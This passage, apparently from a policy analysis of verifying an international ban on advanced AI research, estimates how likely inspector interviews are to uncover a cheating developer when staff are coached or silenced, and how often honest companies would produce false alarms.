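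If privacy raised the chance from 5 to 30 per cent, the difference between these results would be a strong argument for private interviews, but nobody has measured whether privacy has this effect. In his 2000 testimony, ten months before he announced that the United States would not support the protocol, Mahley said he thought that talking to scientists and production workers helped experienced observers to notice anomalies. He also thought that an employee might blow the whistle, but that there was no way to judge how likely this was.

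The interviews would not be independent either. The same lawyers may have prepared all ten people. If the developer split the secret work into small pieces, all ten may be unaware of what the pieces were for. Later interviewees may also learn from earlier ones what the inspectors are asking.

To see how much this matters, suppose that half of all cheating developers silence their entire staff, and that people at the other half are twice as likely to reveal something. The average chance that an interview reveals something stays the same.

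| Average chance per interview | All ten independent | Half of cheating developers silence everyone | All ten reveal it or none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 33 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 97 per cent | 50 per cent | 30 per cent |

In the middle case, a hundred interviews would do no better than 50 per cent, because in half of the companies nobody will ever talk. Interviewing more current staff would then be a waste of time. Inspectors would gain more by finding people whom the developer cannot prepare, such as a contractor, a supplier, or an engineer who left two years ago and lives abroad. The specimen clause's three-year rule may therefore matter more than the number of interviews.

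Interviews can also produce false alarms. If each interview at an honest company had a 2 per cent chance of producing a remark that sounded like a violation, ten interviews would produce at least one such remark 18 per cent of the time. Most companies and researchers would probably be honest. Scher informally guesses that effort on the most advanced AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level once governments banned it. Many apparent admissions could therefore be mistakes, so inspectors would need to check each one against code or computing records before reporting a violation.
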